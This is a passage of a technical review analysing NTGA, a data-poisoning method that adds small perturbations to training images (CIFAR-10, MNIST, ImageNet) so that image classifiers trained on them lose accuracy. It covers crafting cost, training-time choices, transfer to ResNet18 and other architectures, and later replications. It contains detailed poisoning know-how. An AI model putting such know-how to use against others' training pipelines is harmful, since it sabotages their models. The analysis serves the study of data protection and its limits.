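The library also affects what t means. Google's *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict* (2019) divides the exponent by the number of label entries, which is 40,000 for 4,000 images in ten classes. This corresponds to training on the average error rather than the total error used in the derivation above. One step at a given learning rate therefore has a much smaller effect than in the undivided formula.

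To make the calculation manageable, Yuan and Wu divide the training images into blocks of b images and run the algorithm on each block separately. A block of 4,000 images has a matrix of 16 million entries, which takes 64 megabytes. If the validation set has 10,000 images, K̂_mn adds another 160 megabytes. The cubic part of the work falls from n³ to (n/b) × b³ = nb², which is about 156 times less for 50,000 images in blocks of 4,000. Different machines can also process blocks at the same time.

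Memory can still run out, especially with GP-CNN, whose kernel calculation tracks positions within the images. The instructions for Yuan and Wu's code recommend a smaller block if this happens.

Splitting the data into blocks makes the problem smaller but also changes it. Each block's surrogate predicts how networks would behave if trained on that block alone, but the trainer will use all the blocks together. The calculation does not account for whether perturbations from different blocks help or hinder each other.

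### How large the blocks need to be

Yuan and Wu tested four block sizes on CIFAR-10 with GP-FNN as the surrogate. The accuracies at b = 4,000 match their main results for t = 4,096, so they evidently used that training time here. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three of the five target networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. DenseNet121 is a deep convolutional network.

| Block size b | FNN | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | Reported time |
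|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean data | 49.57 | 91.92 | 92.71 | – |
| 1 | 49.20 | 89.78 | 91.14 | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 37.02 | 80.34 | 83.81 | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22.84 | 49.61 | 58.40 | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 20.63 | 39.68 | 47.36 | 34 minutes |

With one image per block, the attack barely works. The formula then describes networks trained on a single image, so there are no similarities between training images to exploit. The largest drop in ResNet18's accuracy, about 31 points, comes between 100 and 1,000 images per block. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 lowers ResNet18's accuracy by another ten points but FNN's by only about two. The tests stop at 4,000, so they do not show whether larger blocks would hurt ResNet18 more.

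Yuan and Wu conclude that collaboration is a key to NTGA's success. The results fit this explanation, but a larger block also gives the surrogate a more realistic training set. Networks trained on 4,000 images resemble the trainer's network more closely than networks trained on 100, which could make the perturbations more effective even if choosing them together had no benefit. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the surrogate's training set large but optimising the perturbations for only a few images at a time.

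### Thirty-four minutes or five hours

The 34 minutes for b = 4,000 seem to contradict the text of the same paper, which gives five hours for generating poisoned CIFAR-10 data with the same block size. The shorter time is probably for a single block, because Yuan and Wu describe it as the time needed to solve the maximisation problem, which their method solves once per block. Ten blocks at 34 minutes each would take about 5.7 hours on one of the NVIDIA V100 graphics processors they used, reasonably close to five. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a later measurement of 5.2 hours.

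On this reading, the reported times are misleading for small blocks. At 5.8 seconds each, 40,000 blocks of one image would take about 64 hours if run one after another, far longer than ten blocks of 4,000. Blocks of 100 would take about 1.9 hours in total and blocks of 1,000 about 2.3 hours, so the stronger attack with blocks of 1,000 takes little extra time.

The times also grow more slowly than the cubic rule predicts. Increasing the block size from 1,000 to 4,000 images should make the cubic part of the calculation take 64 times as long, but the reported time per block rises only about tenfold. Other work, such as computing the similarities to the validation images, probably takes up much of the time at these sizes. The cubic part would take a larger share of the time in larger blocks.

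Hapuarachchi and Xiong list long crafting time as a drawback of NTGA and attribute it to the surrogate model. However, the surrogate needs no training, so the time goes into building the kernel matrices, factorising them and differentiating through the result. An owner with ten graphics processors could protect CIFAR-10 in just over half an hour. A company with millions of images would need hundreds of blocks or more, and would have to repeat the process for new images.

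### One step instead of ten

The owner can save about 90% of the time by running one round with a step size of γ = ε. Starting from P = 0, this single step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the limit. On CIFAR-10, running one round cuts the time for a block of 4,000 images from 34 minutes to 3.5.

Yuan and Wu report that reducing the number of rounds from ten to one does not seem to change the attack's strength significantly. They suggest that the validation loss varies smoothly with P, so the gradient at the start already points in a good direction. Their results support this for short training times. With GP-CNN at t = 8, ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.3% after ten rounds and 32.5% after one.

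The claim does not hold for longer training times. With GP-FNN at t = 4,096, the one-step attack left ResNet18's accuracy at 47.4% instead of 39.7%, and DenseNet121's at 57.3% instead of 47.4%. The attack weakens much more on MNIST. At t = 512, using one round instead of ten raised FNN's accuracy from 1.2% to 44.0%, and raised that of the convolutional target, attacked with GP-CNN, from 19.3% to 81.1%.

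A likely reason is that a gradient is reliable only near the point where the owner computes it. A single step of 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times as large as one of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, goes far beyond that range. Ten smaller steps let the algorithm correct its direction as the similarities change.

Yuan and Wu also repeated the block-size test with one step. ResNet18's accuracy was 55.1% for blocks of 1,000 and 47.4% for blocks of 4,000, so larger blocks still made the attack stronger. Their ResNet18 figures for blocks of 1 and 100 exactly match entries for other networks or settings, including the standard deviations, so they are probably copying errors.

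### Sensitivity to the kernel's parameters

Yuan and Wu set the variance of the random starting values in both surrogates to 1.76 for the weights and 0.18 for the biases, the constant terms in each layer. These values lie on the critical line, a set of combinations at which very deep networks can still pass useful signals from layer to layer.

Yuan and Wu tried four points on this line with GP-FNN. ResNet18's accuracy ranged from 36.0% to 40.2%, DenseNet121's from 42.8% to 48.6%, and FNN's from 19.4% to 21.1%. A weight variance of 1.10 with no bias variance lowered the accuracy of both deep convolutional networks by about four percentage points more than the default did.

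These differences are small compared with the effect of block size, so an owner does not have to tune the variances carefully. But all four combinations lie on the critical line, which an owner can calculate in advance from the nonlinearity. The experiment therefore does not show how much a poor choice away from the line would weaken the attack.

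## How the chosen training time shapes the attack

NTGA attacks the prediction at one chosen training time t, so perturbations crafted for different t exploit different stages of learning. Splitting the kernel matrix into its eigenvectors separates these stages.

### One weight for each pattern

An eigenvector uᵢ of K_nn has one entry for each training image, so it is a pattern of positive and negative values across the training set. If every uᵢ has length 1 and eigenvalue λᵢ, the mean prediction is a sum over the patterns:

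f_m(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) (uᵢ · Y) K_mn uᵢ

where

wᵢ(t) = (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)) / λᵢ.

The product uᵢ · Y measures how much of the labels follows the pattern, and K_mn uᵢ extends the pattern to the validation images. Only the weight wᵢ changes with t.

A pattern has a large eigenvalue when it mostly gives the same sign to images that are similar under the kernel. On MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the pattern with the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across the digits. Fine patterns, which give opposite signs to images that are nearly alike, have small eigenvalues.

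When ηλt is small for every pattern, all the weights are close to ηt. The patterns then add up to the labels themselves, and the prediction reduces to

f_m(t) ≈ ηt K_mn Y.

With ten classes, the score for each class is ηt times the image's total similarity to the training images in that class, so the prediction is the class with the highest total. K_nn no longer appears in the formula, so the similarities between training images don't affect the scores.

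As t grows, each weight rises towards 1/λ. Two patterns with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 start with equal weights but end with weights of 0.01 and 1. On clean data, the larger weights on fine patterns mostly compensate for their small K_mn uᵢ, but they also magnify any change an attacker makes to K_mn along those patterns.

The two-image example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the two training images have opposite labels and a similarity of 0.99. Their difference is then a fine pattern with λ = 0.01. If an attack lowers a − b, the gap between the validation image's two similarities, from 0.005 to −0.005, the prediction after endless training falls from +0.5 to −0.5. At ηt = 1, the same change lowers the prediction only from about +0.005 to about −0.005.

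Choosing t therefore resembles choosing how smooth a model to attack. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared stopping at time t with ridge regression, which trains to the end but penalises large weights. The stopped model's expected error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t. Their proof places no conditions on the input features, so it also covers a network's tangent model.

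### How early is t = 1?

Whether t = 1 falls in the voting regime depends on η, but Yuan and Wu's paper gives no learning rate for the surrogates. Google's code divides its default learning rate of 1 by the number of label entries, so η is 1/40,000 for a block of 4,000 images.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is 4,000 times the average similarity of an image to itself. For GP-FNN on CIFAR-10, Yuan and Wu's variances give a self-similarity of roughly 3 to 5. With the default learning rate, the values of ηλt at t = 1 therefore add up to between 0.3 and 0.5 across all 4,000 patterns. Even if one pattern accounted for the whole sum, its weight would be only about a fifth below ηt, so the vote is a good approximation at t = 1.

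On the same scale, training is still far from finished at t = 4,096, and the surrogate's predictions can change a great deal between that point and t = ∞. By t = 4,096, the surrogate has fitted 63% of a pattern whose eigenvalue is about 10, and less of any finer pattern. The average eigenvalue is 3 to 5, so at least half of the patterns have eigenvalues below 10.

### Smooth and fine perturbations

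Yuan and Wu found that a smaller t gives simpler, lower-frequency perturbations, which change gradually across the picture. At t = ∞ the perturbations are high-frequency and vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, the only difference they could see between clean and altered photographs was the hue, and a colour shift across a whole picture is a very low-frequency change.

The voting formula gives a reason for the smoothness. Take two classes of equal size, with labels +1 and −1, and measure the loss by squared error. While the predictions are close to zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation pⱼ is approximately

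−ηt yⱼ Σᵥ yᵥ ∇k(v, xⱼ + pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the validation images v. Gradient ascent therefore makes each training image less similar to validation images of its own class and more similar to those of the other class. For the simplest kernel, x · x′ / d + β², the gradient of the similarity is just v/d. The perturbation then follows the difference between the two classes' average images. An average of thousands of photographs is a blur, so the perturbation is smooth, and every image in a class gets the same one. The kernels of GP-FNN and GP-CNN are more complicated, so their perturbations need not be identical within a class.

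At t = ∞, the 1/λ weights are largest for fine patterns, which depend on small differences between similar images. The best change to an image then depends on its closest neighbours in the training set, and much less of the detail averages out.

This analysis also weakens the case that NTGA needs collaboration between perturbations. In the voting regime, K_nn⁻¹ drops out and the best change to one image barely depends on the changes to the others. Yet with GP-FNN as the surrogate, NTGA(1) reduced ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.72%, almost the same as the 39.68% under NTGA(4096). Repeating the block-size tests at t = 1 instead of t = 4,096 would check whether large blocks still help when the similarities between training images matter less.

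### Which frequencies networks learn first

Yuan and Wu connect the smooth perturbations to earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. It fitted the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times as large. This preference is called spectral bias, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents it as an established property of ReLU networks.

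However, "frequency" has two meanings here. Rahaman and colleagues measured how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes, whereas Yuan and Wu describe how quickly a perturbation varies across the pixels of a single image. A network's output could in principle vary slowly with its input and still respond to fine texture.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) link the two in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. They added wave-shaped noise to the labels of CIFAR-10 images and measured how readily networks fitted it. The networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but never learned the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data. When the noise varied along particular directions in image space, the networks most readily learned noise that followed the low image frequencies common in photographs. This supports Yuan and Wu's explanation for natural images, although none of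 these experiments used NTGA's perturbations.

### Why the strongest attack in the long run does little harm

Trainers commonly use early stopping, in which they test the network on held-out images during training and keep the version that scores best. An attack that takes effect only after that version appears does not harm it.

Yuan and Wu traced the effect of the chosen training time, t, with the GP-FNN surrogate. Among their attacks on CIFAR-10, NTGA(∞) left the lowest test accuracy after about a million steps of simulated training, but accuracy under that attack had peaked much earlier. FNN, a real network, behaved similarly. When trained with early stopping on images altered for t = 1, it reached 36.05% test accuracy, compared with 25.95% for t = 512 and 20.63% for t = 4,096. For t = ∞ it reached 43.61%, only about six points below the 49.57% it reached with clean training data.

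Rahaman and colleagues saw the same timing with noisy labels on MNIST. Slowly varying noise hurt the network's best validation score, but rapidly varying noise hardly affected it, however strong it was. The network learned the true classes before it fitted the rapidly varying noise, so its validation score peaked between the two.

Other generalization attacks are vulnerable to early stopping too. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet18 on altered CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes and recorded its best accuracy during training. Under one attack, the network had 57.3% accuracy after eight passes but only 8.15% at the end. In general, the faster the network fitted the altered images, the lower its best accuracy was. Random class-specific patterns made from a few low frequencies kept the best accuracy between 43% and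 54%, but it rose to 76% when the patterns included somewhat higher frequencies. They did not test NTGA, and they chose the best version of the network by its accuracy on the test set, which gives early stopping its best possible result.

Early stopping helps reliably only if the trainer has some clean, labelled images to test on. If the held-out images come from the same altered collection, the network's accuracy on them can keep rising while it gets worse on clean images.

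It may also not be the whole reason NTGA(∞) fails. ResNet18 kept 89.90% accuracy on images that GP-FNN had altered for t = ∞, compared with 91.92% on clean images. Perhaps its accuracy would have collapsed later in training, or perhaps the attack relies on fine patterns in the infinite-width kernel that ResNet18 does not share, because it has a finite width and learns its own features. Yuan and Wu report only one accuracy for each network and attack, which is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Comparing ResNet18's best and final accuracy would help.

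### Different networks have different best times

Yuan and Wu trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered for each value of t and measured their test accuracy in per cent. CNN is a finite-width version of the networks on which GP-CNN is based.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean | t = 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | ∞ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GP-FNN | FNN | 49.57 | 36.05 | 35.01 | 32.57 | 25.95 | 20.63 | 43.61 |
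| GP-FNN | CNN | 78.12 | 48.46 | 46.88 | 44.84 | 43.17 | 36.05 | 77.43 |
| GP-FNN | ResNet18 | 91.92 | 39.72 | 37.93 | 36.53 | 39.41 | 39.68 | 89.90 |
| GP-CNN | FNN | 49.57 | 28.84 | 28.81 | 29.00 | 26.51 | 25.20 | 33.50 |
| GP-CNN | CNN | 78.12 | 41.17 | 40.52 | 42.28 | 47.64 | 48.19 | 65.59 |
| GP-CNN | ResNet18 | 91.92 | 34.74 | 33.29 | 34.92 | 44.75 | 52.51 | 81.45 |

Yuan and Wu conclude that a smaller t tends to work better against convolutional networks and a larger t against fully connected ones. They suggest that convolutional networks need fewer examples to learn from images. Such a network would learn the useful patterns sooner, so an attack would also have to take effect sooner.

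This fits the GP-CNN results well. The GP-FNN results fit less well, because CNN's accuracy was lowest at t = 4,096 and ResNet18's varied by only about three points between t = 1 and t = 4,096. The best t depends on the surrogate as well as the target. This may be partly because the same t represents different amounts of learning for different kernels. If GP-CNN's eigenvalues are larger, it will have fitted more of the labels than GP-FNN after the same number of steps.

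The choice matters even more on the two-class ImageNet data. With GP-FNN, ResNet18's accuracy was 76.4% at t = 1 but 98.4% at t = 4,096, close to its clean accuracy of 99.8%. An owner who applied the best GP-FNN setting for CIFAR-10 to these photographs would get almost no protection.

### Choosing t without seeing the target

Yuan and Wu propose that the owner simulate training with the surrogate and choose the t that gives the lowest accuracy at the early-stop point. This requires no real training, and for FNN on CIFAR-10 it correctly picks t = 4,096. In their further simulations, attacks crafted for a small t worked better against surrogates early in training, and those crafted for a large t worked better late in training. The simulations covered 1,200 combinations of depth and weight variance, but every target was an infinitely wide, fully connected network.

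The method is less convincing for an unknown architecture, because the surrogate's steps do not correspond to the trainer's. ResNet18 trained for more than 60,000 steps (200 passes in batches of 128 images), yet the GP-CNN attack that lowered its accuracy most was crafted for t = 8. An owner therefore can't choose t by guessing how long the trainer will train.

For their released datasets, Yuan and Wu chose t based on the measured accuracy of real networks. They used 64 for both surrogates on MNIST, 1 for both on ImageNet, and 4,096 for GP-FNN and 8 for GP-CNN on CIFAR-10. A data owner can do the same by training a few common networks on altered copies of its own images. This gives up some of the advantage of not having to train anything, but the owner can still compute the perturbations without these networks.

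With GP-CNN on CIFAR-10, t = 8 lowered accuracy the most for all three convolutional targets, including DenseNet121, and was within four points of the best setting for both fully connected ones. With t = 4,096, ResNet18 was about 19 points more accurate than with t = 8, and DenseNet121 about 22. A trainer who wants good accuracy on photographs is unlikely to use a fully connected network, so GP-CNN with a small t is probably the safest choice for an owner who knows nothing else about the trainer.

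An owner could also maximise the average loss over several training times. The eigenvectors of K_nn are the same for every t, so predicting at the extra times would add little computation to each round. Yuan and Wu did not try this. Perturbations optimised for several times might be weaker at each one.

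## Measured damage and transfer across architectures

To measure the damage, Yuan and Wu perturbed every image that the target network would train on. They then trained the network with early stopping and tested it on the full set of clean test images. They averaged each result over five runs.

In the grey-box tests, the targets are FNN and CNN, and the attacker uses a surrogate of the same kind. The Return Favor Attack and DeepConfuse use finite surrogates with exactly the target's architecture, while NTGA uses the infinitely wide version. Yuan and Wu note that this favours the two older methods. In the black-box tests, either the surrogate is of the other kind or the target is one of three other networks: ResNet18, DenseNet121 and FNN-ReLU (FNN with ReLU as its nonlinearity).

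The table gives test accuracy in per cent for all the grey-box tests and some of the black-box tests. Random guessing would score 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50% on two-class ImageNet. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under NTGA at any t, with that t in brackets.

| Setting | Dataset | Surrogate type | Target | Clean | Return Favor | DeepConfuse | Best NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
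| Grey-box | MNIST | FNN | FNN | 96.26 | 74.23 | – | 1.20 (512) |
| Grey-box | MNIST | CNN | CNN | 99.49 | 94.92 | 46.21 | 15.64 (64) |
| Grey-box | CIFAR-10 | FNN | FNN | 49.57 | 37.79 | – | 20.63 (4,096) |
| Grey-box | CIFAR-10 | CNN | CNN | 78.12 | 73.80 | 44.84 | 40.52 (8) |
| Grey-box | ImageNet | FNN | FNN | 91.60 | 90.20 | – | 72.40 (8) |
| Grey-box | ImageNet | CNN | CNN | 96.00 | 94.40 | 93.00 | 77.00 (64) |
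| Black-box | MNIST | CNN | FNN | 96.26 | 69.95 | 15.48 | 4.63 (64) |
| Black-box | CIFAR-10 | FNN | ResNet18 | 91.92 | 88.76 | – | 36.53 (64) |
| Black-box | CIFAR-10 | CNN | ResNet18 | 91.92 | 89.54 | 41.10 | 33.29 (8) |
| Black-box | CIFAR-10 | CNN | DenseNet121 | 92.71 | 90.50 | 54.99 | 37.79 (8) |
| Black-box | ImageNet | CNN | ResNet18 | 99.80 | 96.00 | 92.80 | 76.40 (1) |
| Black-box | ImageNet | CNN | DenseNet121 | 98.40 | 90.40 | 92.80 | 74.00 (64) |

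Yuan and Wu give no DeepConfuse results with a fully connected surrogate.

The Return Favor Attack barely affects the two deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. NTGA cuts their accuracy by more than half, and Yuan and Wu call the resulting networks "useless in most practical situations". The size of the pixel changes cannot explain the damage. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added random noise to CIFAR-10 within the same limit of 8/255, and ResNet-18 still reached 90.52% accuracy, compared with 94.56% when trained on clean data.

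### NTGA against DeepConfuse

In the original grey-box results, the best NTGA leaves lower accuracy than DeepConfuse on all three datasets, and lower accuracy than the Return Favor Attack in all six tests. Hapuarachchi and Xiong mistakenly write that NTGA beats these two attacks only in the black-box setting. The mistake may come from Yuan and Wu's remark that the grey-box setting favours the older methods, which is about the fairness of the test and not its outcome.

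The grey-box margin on CIFAR-10 is small, though. NTGA's best result there is about four points lower than DeepConfuse's, and DeepConfuse does better than NTGA at t = 512 and above.

NTGA's lead over DeepConfuse also depends on which version of DeepConfuse it is compared with. With Yuan and Wu's version, ResNet18 kept 41.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues measured 31.10% under DeepConfuse, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, measured 28.77%. Both figures are lower than NTGA's 33.29%, even though these groups' networks were more accurate on clean data than Yuan and Wu's. Yuan and Wu used the released DeepConfuse code but trained it against their own small convolutional network, which may have weakened the attack.

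### How the targets differ from the surrogates

The FNN is the target most like its surrogate. It differs mainly in having finite width and in learning from small random batches instead of the whole training set at once.

The other targets depart further from the theory:

- CNN has 64 channels in each convolutional layer and trains with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.
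- FNN-ReLU also uses Adam, and it trains on cross-entropy.
- Like ResNet18, DenseNet121 trains on cross-entropy with a changing learning rate and random flips and crops. Both networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from the current batch, and connections that skip layers.

The "black-box" tests therefore vary widely in difficulty. Transfer from GP-FNN to FNN-ReLU is a relatively easy test because both represent networks with the same number of fully connected layers. ResNet18 has almost nothing in common with GP-FNN, yet an attack made with GP-FNN reduced ResNet18's test accuracy from 91.92% to 36.53%, about three points above the best result with GP-CNN. This is probably Yuan and Wu's most impressive evidence of transfer.

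Knowing the type of architecture also gives an attacker only a limited advantage. The experiments tested FNN and CNN against both surrogates on all three datasets, and at the best t the matching surrogate did more damage in four of the six comparisons. The two exceptions were CNN on CIFAR-10, where GP-FNN reduced accuracy to 36.05% and GP-CNN to 40.52%, and CNN on ImageNet, where GP-FNN reduced it to 62.40% and GP-CNN to 77.00%.

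### Worse than guessing on MNIST

On MNIST, the fully connected networks reach only about 1% to 5% accuracy at the attack's best settings, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. To score this far below chance, a network must recognise something about the digits and use it to give wrong answers.

NTGA's objective encourages confident wrong answers over guesses, because the attack maximises the validation loss and confident wrong answers have a higher loss. The poisoned two-image example also produced a wrong answer rather than a guess. Fowl and colleagues found a similar effect with a different attack on CIFAR-10, which left ResNet-18 at 6.25% accuracy. They compare the effect to training on wrongly labelled images.

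Relying on systematic errors for protection is risky because a trainer may be able to reverse them. If the network labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 5, a trainer can work out the mapping from a handful of correctly labelled digits and correct the outputs. Yuan and Wu report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the mistakes follow such a simple pattern. With two classes, the trainer could always swap the answers of a network that scores below 50%, so the best outcome for the dataset's owner is an accuracy of exactly 50%.

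On MNIST, the CNN's lowest accuracy is 15.64% with GP-CNN and 26.03% with GP-FNN, despite the large perturbations allowed.

### Weaker results on ImageNet

NTGA is much less effective on the ImageNet photographs of bulbuls and jellyfish. In eight of the ten surrogate-target pairs, accuracy stays above 70% even at the best t. Guessing between the two classes gives 50%. ResNet18, which fell from 99.8% to 76%, kept 53% of its lead over guessing, compared with 28% on CIFAR-10.

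The ImageNet perturbation limit of 0.1 is about three times the CIFAR-10 limit, so a tighter limit cannot be the reason. The ImageNet photographs are larger and far fewer, and the task has only two classes. Yuan and Wu did not vary these factors separately.

The ImageNet figures are also rough. Nearly all of the averages are multiples of 0.2, as five runs on 100 test images would produce. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, so two classes would give 100. With that many images, an accuracy of 76% has a sampling error of about four points. The reported standard deviations do not include this error because all five runs use the same test images. A gap of two or three points between settings on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

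### One training time for every target

The "best NTGA" column overstates the attack's effectiveness because it reports the lowest of six results for each target, and a data owner could not know in advance which result would be lowest.

Using one value of t for every target weakens the attack. In the full results, GP-CNN has 13 combinations of dataset and target: three on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. With t = 8 for all of them, accuracy averages 2.8 points higher than with the best t for each. The average gap is almost the same for t = 1 and t = 64. The worst case at t = 8 is ResNet18 on ImageNet, which keeps 89.20% accuracy instead of 76.40%.

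GP-FNN is more sensitive to the choice of t. Its best single value is t = 64, which loses 5.3 points on average, compared with 10.7 at t = 4,096. Most of the loss at t = 4,096 comes from ImageNet, where the attack has little effect on any of the five targets.

With GP-CNN, NTGA lowers accuracy more than Yuan and Wu's version of DeepConfuse in all 13 combinations, whether t is fixed at 1, 8 or 64. Choosing t after seeing the results therefore does not explain NTGA's lead.

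### Kernels of other depths and weight variances

Yuan and Wu also used their simulations of 1,200 infinitely wide networks to test transfer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without training real architectures. They made every attack with the standard five-layer GP-FNN. The targets covered 30 depths, up to about 100 layers, and 40 weight variances, from about 0.5 to 3.

The attacks worked well across this range, which is evidence that an attack made for one depth and variance also works on other fully connected kernels. Yuan and Wu conclude more broadly that GP-FNN represents "networks of different types", but the test doesn't support this. None of the targets has convolutional layers, a finite width or the ability to learn features, and those are the differences most likely to stop an attack from transferring.

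To save time, Yuan and Wu used only 512 training images from each dataset, which further weakens the test. The scale of their CIFAR-10 accuracy plots stops at 37%, so even kernels trained on clean data had little accuracy to lose. Many of the 1,200 combinations also lie away from the critical line. Very deep networks in that region tend to do badly even on clean data, so low accuracy there is not evidence that the attack worked.

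### Later measurements on ResNet-18

Several groups have since measured NTGA on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, without any defence, and their results differ widely.

Yu and colleagues almost certainly copied their NTGA figure of 33.29% from Yuan and Wu's table, so it should not count as a replication. They write that they generated the perturbations with the official code, and they clearly trained at least the clean network themselves, because its accuracy is 94.69% instead of Yuan and Wu's 91.92%. But the two NTGA figures are identical, even though Yuan and Wu's five runs had a standard deviation of 1.71 points. Even if a new experiment had the same true average, a run would match the old figure to two decimal places less than once in 400 attempts. Yu and colleagues' figure for the attack by Fowl and colleagues is also identical to the original 6.25%, while their figures for DeepConfuse and several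 other attacks are new.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained ResNet-18 on the data that Yuan and Wu released. Its accuracy was 40.78%, compared with 94.37% when trained on clean data. Two papers from 2026 report much greater damage. Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, measured 23.11%, compared with 94.45% for clean data. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, measured 11.83%, barely better than guessing, compared with 93.40% for clean data.

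The gap between 11.83% and 40.78% is too large to come from random starting weights. The released CIFAR-10 data include one version for each surrogate, so the groups may have used different versions of the attack. Yuan and Wu's ResNet18 results were 39.68% for the GP-FNN version and 33.29% for the GP-CNN version. The 40.78% from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is close to the GP-FNN result, but neither version's result is close to 11.83%.

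The training recipe probably matters too. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data and Yuan and Wu for 200. Yuan and Wu also stopped early, which usually helps the trainer, so reporting accuracy at the end of training could give a lower figure for the same data. Running one recipe on both released versions would resolve much of this uncertainty. The current results let a data owner expect ResNet-18 to lose more than half of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the trainer doesn't counter the perturbations, but they don't support a more precise estimate.

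### Architectures outside the original tests

A vision transformer is a harder test of transfer than another convolutional network because it cuts an image into patches and learns which ones to combine, and neither of NTGA's surrogates works this way. In an appendix, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that a vision transformer reached 32.67% accuracy when trained on NTGA data, compared with 84.99% on clean data. It kept about 30% of its above-chance accuracy, while their ResNet-18 kept about 36%, so a trainer would gain nothing by switching from ResNet-18 to this transformer.

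Pretrained networks have had mixed results. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 39.24% accuracy for a VGG19, an older convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on NTGA's CIFAR-10 images. A pretrained ResNet50 reached 55.32% in tests by Hapuarachchi and Xiong.

Zhu and colleagues compared six models, from a linear classifier to ResNet-18, under various generalization attacks and found that shallower models generally lost less accuracy. Yuan and Wu's NTGA results fit this pattern with the GP-CNN surrogate but not with GP-FNN. Under GP-CNN at t = 8, FNN kept 48% of its above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CNN kept 45%, while ResNet18 kept 28% and DenseNet121 34%. Under GP-FNN at t = 4,096, FNN lost the most, keeping 27%, while DenseNet121 kept 45%. For NTGA, the match between surrogate and target seems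 to matter at least as much as depth.

The same appendix by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues has figures for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, from an experiment to test whether networks trained on altered images had learned anything useful. They trained each network on NTGA data and saved its weights after every pass. They then froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, so the figures do not measure accuracy without a defence. The table gives the best test accuracy from any saved version, in per cent, next to the result for a network whose frozen layers still had random weights.

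| Network | Frozen layers trained on NTGA data | Random frozen layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 57.12 | 35.97 |
| VGG-16 | 56.03 | 35.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 61.24 | 48.08 |

The networks had learned features that help to classify clean images, although their own last layers used those features badly. Their accuracy remained far below the 94.37% that ResNet-18 reaches with clean training. But NTGA does not completely prevent a trainer from learning from the images, and ResNet-18's features kept improving as it trained on the altered data.

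## Why the perturbations work and why they transfer

Perturbations made with GP-FNN more than halve ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though ResNet18 has almost nothing in common with the networks that GP-FNN represents. Yuan and Wu attribute this transfer to the surrogate, but later researchers attribute it to the perturbations themselves, which are patterns simple enough for almost any network to learn.

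### Averaging, universality and smoothness

The surrogate's prediction is an average over infinitely many randomly initialized networks, so an attack on it cannot exploit the quirks of one set of weights. This is a good reason to expect the attack to work without access to the trainer's weights. But every network in the average has the same architecture, so the argument explains transfer from GP-FNN to FNN but not to ResNet18.

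Yuan and Wu appeal to universal approximation to explain why the attack transfers to unknown architectures. The theorem states that for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, some wide enough network approximates it as closely as desired. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, and two universal approximators can learn very different functions from the same images. Their results show that universality isn't enough for transfer. GP-FNN represents the same networks at t = 4,096 and at t = ∞, so it is equally universal at both, yet the attack at t = 4,096 more than halves ResNet18's accuracy, while the attack at t = ∞ barely affects it.

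Yuan and Wu's smoothness argument is more promising. Gradient ascent alters the training data to raise the surrogate's loss. If that loss is a jagged function of the data, the ascent may end on a narrow peak that other networks do not share. If the function is smooth, the ascent is more likely to end on a broad peak where other networks' loss is high too. Yuan and Wu illustrate this with a drawing of hypothetical loss landscapes. Their measurements concern the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the training data. Large eigenvalues mean sharp curvature, and wider networks tend to have smaller eigenvalues.

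This evidence is a correlation between width and curvature. Wider networks also follow the kernel formula more closely, and their predictions depend less on their random initialization. Either change could help an attack transfer. A cleaner test would vary the curvature while keeping the width fixed.

The results for different training times come close to such a test. At small t, the surrogate's prediction barely depends on K_nn⁻¹, so it should change more smoothly with the data. GP-CNN attacks do transfer to ResNet18 much better at small t than at large t, but t also changes the stage of training at which the attack takes effect. With GP-FNN, raising t from 1 to 4,096 makes the attack on FNN stronger, which smoothness alone would not explain.

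Yuan and Wu also noticed that GP-FNN and GP-CNN produce similar-looking perturbations. They suggest that infinitely wide convolutional networks without pooling behave much like fully connected ones. If so, the two surrogates are more alike than they appear, which may explain why matching the surrogate to the target gives only a limited advantage.

### A pattern that gives away the class

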